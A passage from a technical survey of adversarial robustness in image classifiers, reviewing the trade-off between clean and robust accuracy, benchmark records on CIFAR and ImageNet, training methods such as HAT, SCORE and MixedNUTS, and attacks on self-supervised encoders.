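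Training the generator on new photographs also helps. For Tiny-ImageNet, Wang and colleagues compared a generator trained on that dataset with one trained on all of ImageNet, which contains more photographs of the same classes. A million images from the first generator raised clean accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6% and robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. The same number from the second raised them to 65.2% and 31.3%.

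### Scaling laws and the current record

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of images D. With perfectly realistic images, one of these formulas is

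$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. With less realistic images, both B and E are larger.

The formulas made useful predictions at practical sizes. A network chosen using them beat the previous record with the same amount of computation and less than a third of the parameters, and a larger one reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. But the fitted E implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the paper's best model, so the 90% limit is a very long extrapolation. The limit also applies only to robust accuracy, not clean accuracy, and to one family of networks (Wide ResNets) and one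 training method.

Two later models have higher robust accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer on the 50 million images that Wang and colleagues had generated (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). *MeanSparse* (2024) modifies a network after training by blocking small variations of each feature around its average value. According to Bunzel's survey of July 2026, a model modified this way holds the record on the RobustBench leaderboard.

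| Model | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, baseline | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 million | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| *MeanSparse* | as trained before modification | 93.6% | 75.3% |

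The last two gains came from a different architecture with longer training and from a change made after training, not from more images. The transformer's clean accuracy is 2.2 points higher than the record holder's, and its robust accuracy is almost the same.

### People on perturbed images

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer match their labels. They had three members of the research team classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. The three averaged about 64% accuracy, 25 percentage points lower than on the clean versions. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

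The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid. For each of these, at most one of four judges (the three people and the AI model GPT-4) gave the correct label, and no person gave it with high confidence. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% and the people's 96.5%.

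The attack behind the 90.5% figure targeted the network, not the people, so the figure isn't a human robust accuracy in the usual sense. An attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. The sample was also very small, at three team members. Still, the test weakens Raghunathan and colleagues' argument that a classifier without a trade-off must exist because people are both accurate and robust. At 8/255, an attack may change what people see in about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images. If some attacked cats look like ordinary dogs, those images partly meet the condition of the Tsipras theorem, and the data could force a small trade-off. However, the fact that people see a dog in an image doesn't prove that the image could occur as an unaltered photograph of one.

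### Whether more data closes the clean gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for simple Gaussian and binary data that extra samples can widen the difference in clean error between robust and normal models before they start to narrow it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more data can also lower the clean accuracy of a robust model. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, the same work finds that the difference eventually vanishes for weak attackers but remains, even with unlimited data, for attackers strong enough to change the true label.

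On CIFAR-10, the evidence mostly suggests that the gap in clean accuracy between robust and normal models narrows with more data. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by less as they increased the number of labelled images. For small perturbation budgets, robust self-training had a lower clean error than normal training at every training-set size they tried, although the normal models weren't trained on the unlabelled images. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best robust models are still less accurate on clean images than the best normal ones.

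Varying the TRADES weight β is another way to check for a trade-off. In the original experiment of Zhang and colleagues, a higher β lowered clean accuracy but raised robust accuracy. When Wu and colleagues used 50 million generated images, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and also slightly lowered robust accuracy, from 71.2% to 70.7%. Over this range, giving up clean accuracy didn't improve robustness. The trade-off must return at lower values, because β = 0 is normal training, but Wu and colleagues didn't test any value below 2.

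None of these results show that features learned without labels are more robust. In self-training, a classifier that learned from human labels assigns classes to the "unlabelled" images, and the final network trains on those classes. Wang and colleagues' generator also used the human labels, because it produced images of a requested class. The extra images mainly add inputs on which to train the network to be both correct and stable.

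*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of learned features. It trains the classifier on a diffusion model's images and also aligns the classifier's internal representations with those of the diffusion model. This alignment consistently improved adversarial training. Diffusion models learn to remove noise, which is a self-supervised task. With any self-supervised pretraining, a gain over training on the labelled images alone could come from the learned features or from the additional images. Separating the two requires comparing pretraining with robust self-training on the same images.

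## Benchmark records of the clean accuracy that robust models lose

Robust models lose less clean accuracy when they train on more images, but nearly all still lose some. To measure this loss, Bunzel took 186 models from four RobustBench rankings and compared the clean accuracy of each with that of normally trained models. Papers on robustness rarely do this because they usually compare a new robust model with earlier robust ones.

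The resulting benchmark, VanillaBench, uses several baselines. Three are normal models from Papers with Code, a public collection of published results: the best model, the best up to the year the robust model appeared, and the median. Another is a normal model with the same architecture as the robust one, or a similar architecture if Bunzel found no published figure for an exact match. The table gives the mean difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

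| Ranking | Models | Against the best | Against the same-year best | Against the median | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.9 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −29.4 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −17.8 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

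A user who chooses a robust model over the most accurate normal model available gives up the difference in their clean accuracy. Comparing the robust model with a normal model of matched architecture comes closer to measuring how much accuracy robust training itself removes.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench, a network modified with *MeanSparse*, has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. It is 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best normal model. The ten most robust models are also about 5.9 points behind on average, compared with 12.0 for all 98, so more robust models tend to be more accurate on clean images too. But the leading models combine larger networks, better training and more images, which can raise both accuracies at once and hide a trade-off within any one method.

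The gap has also narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. The best normal model improved more slowly, so the gap between the two fell from 25.0 to 13.7 points.

### Problems with the baselines

Only 90 of the 184 architecture matches are exact. For WideResNet-70-16, a 70-layer convolutional network that many of the leading robust models use, Bunzel substitutes the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The larger network would probably do better with normal training, so this substitution makes the loss of clean accuracy in robust models look too small. Even exact matches are uncertain by about a percentage point. Bunzel's baseline for WideResNet-28-10 is 96.0%, but the normally trained WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has 94.78%.

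The matched gap of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 is too large, apparently because it includes a baseline from CIFAR-10. Bunzel puts the top CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its matched baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The mean over exact matches, 14.0 points, is more reliable, although it covers only ten models.

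Bunzel reports that a robust model has higher clean accuracy than its matched baseline on two rankings, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks and by 0.39 on ImageNet. But the ImageNet model is a normally trained ResNet-50 with 0% robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues include in their ranking for reference. Its clean accuracy of 76.52% is 0.39 points above the usual figure for that architecture, 76.13%, and the mean clean accuracy that Bunzel gives for the 30 ImageNet models is correct only if this network is one of them. Without it, the mean matched gap on ImageNet would be about 8.8 points.

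The ℓ2 case is a real robust model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 95.74% clean and 82.32% robust accuracy, but it was trained on extra photographs and its baseline is the smaller WideResNet-40-8. Its clean accuracy is slightly below Bunzel's 96.0% for WideResNet-28-10. When a robust model and its baseline match exactly on the CIFAR rankings, the robust model always has lower clean accuracy. The smallest losses are 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks, 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, and 6.9 points on CIFAR-100.

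Robust models and their baselines also differ in training. For the ImageNet baselines, Bunzel uses each architecture's original published training recipe rather than later, improved ones, which again makes the accuracy lost to robustness look smaller. Many leading robust models on CIFAR-10 trained on millions of generated images, while their baselines did not. Raghunathan and colleagues found that extra images improve normal models too.

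Extra training data biases the comparison with the best normal models in the opposite direction. The ImageNet record of 91.0% belongs to CoCa, which learned from billions of images outside ImageNet. VanillaBench has a separate baseline for models without extra data, but it relies on Papers with Code labels to identify them, and its best ImageNet accuracy is still 91.0%. So part of the 17.9-point gap comes from the amount of pretraining data rather than from robustness.

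### The current records

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any accepted attack has found, which can be well below the AutoAttack figure that Bunzel used. The *MeanSparse* network is no longer first on CIFAR-10 in the April 2026 standings. The modification also blocks the gradients an attacker needs, and an attack that uses a smooth approximation to compute them lowers the network's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. This is below the 73.71% of the network by Bartoldson and colleagues that *MeanSparse* modified, so the apparent gain has disappeared. It has also disappeared on CIFAR-100, where the modified network has 42.25% and the original has 42.66%.

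Another CIFAR-10 entry, which adds a layer based on differential equations, had 93.73% clean accuracy and 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. When RobustBench added adversarial examples made for a related network, its robust accuracy fell to 64.20%.

Wu and colleagues' vision transformers score higher under AutoAttack than the listed leaders on all three CIFAR benchmarks, but they don't appear in these standings. The ImageNet leader is MIMIR, whose training includes masked image modelling.

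| Benchmark | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Wu and colleagues (unlisted) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Wu and colleagues (unlisted) | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | Wu and colleagues (unlisted) | 82.45% | 44.07% |
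| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

A clean accuracy of 97.00% is higher than any of Bunzel's matched baselines for wide convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. This doesn't show that the trade-off has vanished for small ℓ2 budgets, because the fair baseline is the same transformer trained normally, for as long and on the same 50 million generated images, and Wu and colleagues don't report one. The best normal models reach 99.5%, so the transformer might be considerably more accurate with normal training.

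The rankings also leave out whole families of defences. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that have usable gradients, make no random choices and don't run an optimisation loop at test time, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder.

### Adversarial training and natural changes to images

ARES-Bench, an older benchmark, tests for a different drawback of robustness. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models, including models trained normally, pretrained on larger datasets or without labels, and trained adversarially. They measured accuracy under attack and on images that differ from ImageNet in other ways, such as drawings, unusual viewpoints and common corruptions.

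For a given architecture, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on most of these other datasets. Liu and colleagues call this trade-off "inherent", but comparing trained models can only show that current methods produce it. They found that robust networks rely more on shapes and coarse patterns than normally trained ones do, and that these features generalize poorly to real-world changes in images.

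Adversarial training usually improves average accuracy across the corruptions in the CIFAR-10 test, but it can reduce accuracy on particular ones. In a small CIFAR-10 demonstration by Croce and colleagues, a normal network classified 74.4% of heavily fogged images correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly.

Liu and colleagues also plotted accuracy over a range of attack budgets instead of reporting it at just one. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the studies' different budgets. When they trained both kinds adversarially, transformers did much better. The best architecture, Swin, had more than 60% robust accuracy at 4/255 in their tests, and its largest version has 59.56% on RobustBench.

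### Separating clean and adversarial images during training

If the training method causes some of the loss, changing the method should recover accuracy without new data. One candidate cause is batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Adversarial examples produce different means and variances from clean images, so statistics computed on a mixture of the two fit neither well.

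AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020), keeps a separate set of normalisation layers for adversarial examples and shares all other weights. At test time, the network uses only the layers for clean images. On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%, so training on adversarial examples doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy. But the result isn't a counterexample to the trade-off, because AdvProp is designed to improve clean accuracy, not to resist attacks, and in deployment there is no way to know which set of layers an incoming image needs.

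Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) use the same separation in AR-AT, a method designed for robustness. AR-AT builds on methods that penalise a network when an image and its adversarial version have different internal representations. The gradient of this penalty often points against the gradient of the classification loss, because one easy way to make two representations equal is to discard information that distinguishes the classes. In AR-AT, the penalty pulls the adversarial representation towards the clean one but doesn't change the clean one. BYOL and similar self-supervised methods also stop gradients on one side, to keep all their outputs from becoming the same.

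### Changing the definition of a robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) that the usual robust error asks for the wrong thing. It requires the prediction for an attacked image x′ to match the label of the original image x, even if the attack has changed what the image most plausibly shows. Let $p(y|x)$ be the true probability of each label given the image and $p_\theta(y|x)$ the network's prediction. The usual error and their replacement, SCORE, are then

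$$\max_{x'} KL\left(p(y|x) \,\|\, p_\theta(y|x')\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{x'} KL\left(p(y|x') \,\|\, p_\theta(y|x')\right).$$

A network that predicts the true probabilities everywhere has zero SCORE error and the best possible clean accuracy, so accuracy and robustness can't conflict under this definition. This holds even on the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, because when the attacker makes an input look like a typical member of the other class, SCORE counts that class as the right answer.

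This settles the question only for images whose true label probabilities change within the budget. If a cat remains plainly a cat under every perturbation of up to 8/255, the two definitions agree, and a network that classifies it as a dog is wrong under both. The test by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that attacks change what people see in about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, so the choice of definition matters for only a minority of images.

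Nobody knows the true label probabilities of attacked images, so Pang and colleagues train with a bound on a squared-distance version of this error. RobustBench still scores the resulting networks in the usual way.

### Reducing excess margin

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) attribute part of the lost clean accuracy to adversarial training moving decision boundaries too far from the training images. Robustness requires the boundary to be at least ε from each image, but in some directions adversarial training moves it much further, into regions where images of other classes lie.

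Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds a third example for each training image x. This helper example is x + 2δ, where δ is the perturbation that the attack finds, and its label is the class that a normally trained network assigns to the attacked image x + δ. The network learns to give the same answer at x + δ as at x, but to give the helper's label at x + 2δ, which keeps the decision boundary between x + δ and x + 2δ.

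RobustBench lists several CIFAR-10 networks that share an architecture and were all trained on a million generated images. The baseline comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021).

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Baseline | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| PreActResNet-18 | HAT | 86.86% | 57.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Baseline | 87.33% | 60.73% |
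| WideResNet-28-10 | HAT | 88.16% | 60.97% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | SCORE | 88.61% | 61.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Baseline | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | SCORE | 89.01% | 63.35% |

HAT improved both clean and robust accuracy, and its clean gain was much larger on the smallest network. SCORE improved both on the medium network, but on the largest it gained half a point of clean accuracy and lost almost a point of robust accuracy. In RobustBench's CIFAR-100 results, HAT raised the small network's clean accuracy from 56.87% to 61.50% and slightly raised its robust accuracy, whereas SCORE again improved one accuracy and lowered the other. These networks also differ in other training details, so the method may not explain all of each difference.

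Changing the loss function can also improve both clean and robust accuracy. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) tests a smoothed adversarial loss from a family that includes cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, this loss beat TRADES by 2.54 points in clean accuracy and 1.12 points in robust accuracy with the same architecture.

### Robust Alignment

A newer method uses smaller perturbations on images near the decision boundary during adversarial training. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines these as images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can fool. On CIFAR-10, reducing their perturbations to a tenth of the budget or to zero barely changed robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other images greatly lowered robust accuracy.

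Their explanation is that full-strength attacks on boundary images contain few patterns that carry over to new images. They just make the boundary more complicated. The method therefore uses weaker attacks on these images and adds a term that asks the network to behave smoothly between examples. It takes two augmented versions of an image, a and b, attacks each to get a′ and b′, and trains the network f towards

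$$f(\lambda a' + (1-\lambda) b') \approx \lambda f(a) + (1-\lambda) f(b),$$

where λ is between 0 and 1. The idea is that the network's internal representation should change gradually as the perturbation grows, as long as the label stays the same. This is nearly the opposite of AR-AT, which tries to keep the representation from changing. Both methods were built to reduce the same trade-off, so a method's success is weak evidence for the explanation behind it.

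The gains over ordinary adversarial training are small. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 83.69%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.74% to 47.94%. With a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy rose from 87.49% to 87.54%, and robust accuracy from 50.96% to 51.76%. On CIFAR-100, the smaller network gained 2.0 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of robust accuracy, but the larger one gained only robust accuracy.

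A second version of the method, with a more advanced loss, reached 52.10% robust accuracy with the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, 0.3 points higher than the first version, but its clean accuracy was 4.7 points lower, at 82.80%. Wang, Ye and colleagues compare their networks only with other adversarially trained ones. RobustBench's normal WideResNet-28-10 is 7 points more accurate on clean images than the first version.

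### Mixing a robust and an accurate classifier

The largest recoveries of clean accuracy come from combining two networks. MixedNUTS, by Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), averages the predicted probabilities of a robust network h and an accurate but brittle network g:

$$\alpha\, h(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(x).$$

An attacker can make g give any answer with full confidence, but the mixture is still right if h's probability for the true class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.8, for instance, a lead of more than 0.25 is enough. On clean images where h is unsure, g can correct h's mistakes.

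This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS exaggerates that difference by transforming the robust network's scores before mixing. The transformation has only three parameters, and neither network needs further training.

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. The leading single network of the same type as its robust component has 75.22% and 42.66%, so mixing raises clean accuracy by 7.9 points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.9 points. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rises by 1.9 points and robust accuracy falls by 1.0. On ImageNet, MixedNUTS has 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy, compared with 78.92% and 59.56% for a robust Swin network alone.

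Adaptive smoothing, an earlier mixture that uses a third network to set the weights, has 95.23% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the highest of any robust model in VanillaBench's ℓ∞ ranking. (Bunzel credits this result to MixedNUTS, which has 95.19%.) On CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing has 85.21% clean accuracy but only 38.72% robust accuracy.

A mixture is a single function from images to labels, so it is evidence of how accurate and robust one classifier can be. The CIFAR-100 result suggests that robustness didn't require losing most of the clean accuracy that the robust network lacks. Some of the gain may come from data, though, because RobustBench lists these mixtures as using extra images. They also take more computation, since every image goes through at least two networks.

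Results like these set a minimum for what is achievable. A single classifier would refute the claim that robustness always reduces accuracy at that budget if it matched the clean accuracy of a normal classifier of the same size, trained on the same images, and withstood attacks designed against it. Failures can't prove the claim, because nearly every leaderboard entry uses some variant of adversarial training. The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy on RobustBench, but neither figure was a limit, since later networks have exceeded the first by 6.5 points and the second by almost 30.

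## Attacks on self-supervised and supervised encoders trained without adversarial examples

Nearly all the leading robust models get their robustness from adversarial training with human labels. If the labels made normal networks brittle, an encoder pretrained without them should resist attacks even without training on adversarial examples. Li and colleagues measured near-zero robust accuracy for self-supervised encoders under AutoAttack, which counts against this idea, but several comparisons with supervised encoders seem to support it.

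An early study, *Self-supervised Adversarial Training* (2019), found self-supervised features clearly more robust than supervised ones on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a similar set of photographs. The final classifier gave each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours, the training images with the most similar features. This vote changes in jumps, so a gradient attack needs a smooth approximation of it, and the measured robustness depends on how good the approximation is.

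An attacker can also ignore the classifier and target the encoder. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (2022) describes an "impersonation" attack that makes an image x look to the encoder f like an image x′ from another class:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \left\| f(x+\delta) - f(x') \right\|.$$

Against MoCo v2, a contrastive encoder, this attack altered photographs of cats so that the encoder gave them the features of dogs. The altered photographs then fooled a linear probe that the attacker had no access to. If two images have nearly the same feature vector, almost any classifier that uses those features will give both the same label, so the weakness is in the encoder.

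### Eight encoders with the same architecture

The broadest comparison, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025), tested seven self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders and one supervised one, all pretrained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images. Besides SimCLR, BYOL and DINO, the self-supervised methods were MoCo v3 (contrastive, with a slowly updated copy of the encoder), SwAV (which predicts the cluster that another view of the image falls into), and Barlow Twins and VICReg (which match two views while keeping the features uncorrelated). Differences in robustness therefore can't come from the architecture or the images, but the length of training and the image augmentations varied.

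Of the 34 attacks on each encoder, 18 computed a separate perturbation for every image and 16 added a single pattern, called a universal perturbation, to all images. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe. The last two columns are for PGD with 20 steps.

| Encoder | Clean | Mean, all attacks | Mean, image-specific | Mean, universal | PGD, ε = 0.25/255 | PGD, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
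| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 31.4% | 38.0% | 35.3% | 0.4% |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 34.0% | 47.8% | 42.4% | 1.1% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% | 32.9% | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.7% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 37.0% | 33.1% | 41.3% | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% | 33.1% | 40.2% | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 27.3% | 41.9% | 25.7% | 0.2% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% | 27.9% | 37.8% | 26.5% | 0.2% |
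| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 38.3% | 26.6% | 0.3% |

Çağatan and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that self-supervised models are "consistently" more robust than supervised ones on ImageNet. Four of the seven self-supervised models have a higher mean accuracy under attack than the supervised model, but DINO, SwAV and SimCLR have a lower one. SwAV also loses a larger share of its clean accuracy than the supervised model does (57% against 55%).

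The count of four may also be too high. Barlow Twins and VICReg score within 0.1 points of each other under most of the image-specific attacks. On a dataset of pet photographs, they have the same clean accuracy (89.13%) and, to two decimal places, the same scores under both one-step attacks. Two separately trained networks would rarely agree so closely, so Çağatan and colleagues may have tested one set of weights twice.

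MoCo v3 has the best mean, 6 points above the supervised model. About three quarters of that lead comes from the universal perturbations, which are generally a weaker test because the attacker can't adapt them to each image. Against image-specific attacks, its lead is 2.7 points.

### What the averages hide

A mean over 34 attacks is not a robust accuracy, because it weights weak attacks as heavily as strong ones. Seven of the 34 attacks leave the supervised model above 60% accuracy, and another seven leave it below 2%. One of the weak attacks changes a single pixel and lowers the model's accuracy by only 3 points. Adding more weak attacks would raise every mean in the table without making any model more robust.

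Two of the image-specific attacks reduce the accuracy of all eight models to 0.2% or less. These two search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification instead of staying within a fixed budget, so their success is weak evidence of how robust the models are at a given ε.

The PGD attacks do have fixed budgets, which Çağatan and colleagues list as 0.25 and 1 in ℓ∞ without giving a unit. The unit must be 1/255, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image. These budgets are a sixteenth and a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

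The encoders differ mainly at the smaller budget, where MoCo v3 keeps 42.4% accuracy and the supervised model 35.3%. At 1/255, no ResNet-50 encoder keeps more than 1.5%. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a quarter of the smaller value commonly used for ImageNet, they keep between 0.7% and 5.2%. For comparison, the adversarially trained network at the top of the RobustBench ImageNet ranking has 59.7% robust accuracy at 4/255. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also leaves every ResNet-50 below 5%.

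More pretraining data doesn't change this. In the supplement to the conference version, Çağatan and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pretrained on more than 140 million images. Forty steps of PGD at 1/255 reduce the base-size model's accuracy from 84.4% to 0.7%. A masked autoencoder falls from 83.6% to 1.9%, but its developers had partly fine-tuned it with labels, so it isn't a pure test of self-supervision. The highest accuracy at this perturbation size is 8.4%, from a DINO transformer with about four times as many parameters as the ResNet-50s.

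Averages are even less reliable for comparing transformers with convolutional networks. Three of the universal attacks, originally designed for convolutional networks, lower the accuracy of the DINO and MoCo v3 transformers by less than a point. Another reduces every transformer to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing, but leaves the ResNet-50 versions of the same methods above 67%. These scores may depend more on how well the attacks carry over to a new architecture than on how robust the encoders are.

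### Linear probes, fine-tuning and an opposite result

Çağatan and colleagues then transferred the encoders to nine smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and collections of aircraft, flowers and food. With linear probes, all seven self-supervised encoders had a higher mean accuracy under attack (32.4% to 40.3%) than the supervised one (31.2%). Most of them were also more accurate on clean images, which accounts for some of the difference.

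Under a one-step attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.25/255, the result is the opposite. The supervised encoder falls from 91.4% to 42.8% and so loses 53% of its accuracy, while the self-supervised ones lose between 58% and 79%. The supervised encoder also loses the smallest share on CIFAR-100. The full CIFAR-10 results show how much the ranking depends on the attack:

| Encoder | Clean | One step, 0.25/255 | PGD, 0.25/255 | One step, 1/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
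|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 91.4% | 42.8% | 36.9% | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| MoCo v3 | 94.7% | 33.0% | 35.2% | 52.5% | 0.0% |
| SimCLR | 91.0% | 37.9% | 23.5% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| SwAV | 93.9% | 19.4% | 21.0% | 47.5% | 0.0% |

When the budget of the one-step attack rises from 0.25/255 to 1/255, the supervised encoder goes from best to worst, and the self-supervised encoders score higher than before. Their higher scores can't reflect real robustness, because every perturbation allowed at 0.25/255 is also allowed at 1/255. The gradient is a good guide to the loss only close to the original image, so one long step can overshoot the region where the classifier makes mistakes. PGD avoids this by taking short steps, and at 1/255 it makes all the encoders misclassify practically every image.

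To explain the one-step results, Çağatan and colleagues compared how far the attack moves the probe's output scores, l, with how far it moves the encoder's features, f:

$$M = \frac{\text{mean}\,\|l - l_{adv}\|_2}{\text{mean}\,\|f - f_{adv}\|_2}.$$

On CIFAR-10, M is 0.7 for the supervised encoder and between 1.7 and 4.2 for the others, so the probes on self-supervised features amplify disturbances more. But M depends on the scale of the features. Halving all the features and doubling the probe's weights would double M without changing any predictions. A second ratio, based on changes in direction, avoids that problem and predicts the accuracy losses fairly well for linear probes. This is weak evidence about the cause, because there are only eight encoders and two of them may be the same.

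Full fine-tuning on clean images narrows the differences between encoders. Across the nine datasets, the supervised encoder's mean accuracy under attack rises to 47.6%, compared with 51.7% for MoCo v3, 46.6% for SwAV and 45.4% for SimCLR. With linear probes, an encoder's vulnerability on ImageNet strongly predicts its vulnerability on the other datasets (a rank correlation of 0.93). After fine-tuning, the correlation is only 0.12 for image-specific attacks but still 0.88 for universal perturbations. The choice of pretraining method therefore matters much less for image-specific attacks once the whole network has been retrained.

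The fine-tuning figures warrant some caution because readers can't recompute the averages from the detailed tables in the preprint. For at least five datasets, those tables contain the same 18 rows of image-specific results, which are copies of the linear-probe results for aircraft.

In object detection and in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, self-supervised pretraining did little to protect against attacks. With frozen encoders, attacks cut the segmentation score on a standard dataset by 73% to 78%, whichever encoder the network used. In a 2024 benchmark that Çağatan and colleagues cite, Kowalczuk and colleagues also tested self-supervised encoders across several tasks and concluded that the encoders' robustness needs broad improvement.

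### Whether the kind of self-supervision matters

Gupta and colleagues argued in 2022 that contrastive learning makes networks more vulnerable than supervised learning does. As Çağatan and colleagues summarise the argument, contrastive training spreads images evenly over a sphere in feature space. It also pushes apart two different photographs of cats, since it has no labels to show that they belong together. Both effects would make it easier for a small perturbation to move an image into another class.

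Çağatan and colleagues say their results contradict this, because MoCo v3 is contrastive and has the best mean score, while DINO, which isn't contrastive, does badly. But SimCLR is also contrastive and has the lowest mean score on ImageNet, as Gupta and colleagues would predict. The contrastive objective therefore can't determine the ranking. The ranking also depends on the architecture. In the smaller transformers, DINO keeps 41.7% mean accuracy under attack and MoCo v3 only 28.5%, the reverse of their order as ResNet-50s.

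The success of MoCo v3 is hard to explain from these experiments. Across the three versions of MoCo, mean accuracy under attack rose from 17.4% to 32.4% and then 40.5%. Çağatan and colleagues credit extra layers that the method uses only during pretraining, and suggest that the slowly updated copy of the encoder also helps. But all three versions have that copy, and so does DINO. The versions also differ in batch size and augmentations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

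Longer pretraining raised both clean accuracy and mean accuracy under attack. When pretraining increased from 100 to 1,000 passes through the data, MoCo v3's clean accuracy rose from 68.9% to 74.6% and its mean accuracy under attack rose from 35.7% to 40.5%. However, its accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 fell from 5.4% to 4.8%. These encoders show no trade-off between clean accuracy and mean accuracy under attack, but they also never become robust enough for a trade-off to appear at standard budgets.

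Mehlman and Narayanan (2025) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features* that contrastive features resist perturbations better than supervised ones, though they aren't better in every respect. A classifier that uses contrastive features can still have low robust accuracy, because a stable feature may carry little information about the class, or none if it has the same value for every image.

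### Diffusion models as encoders

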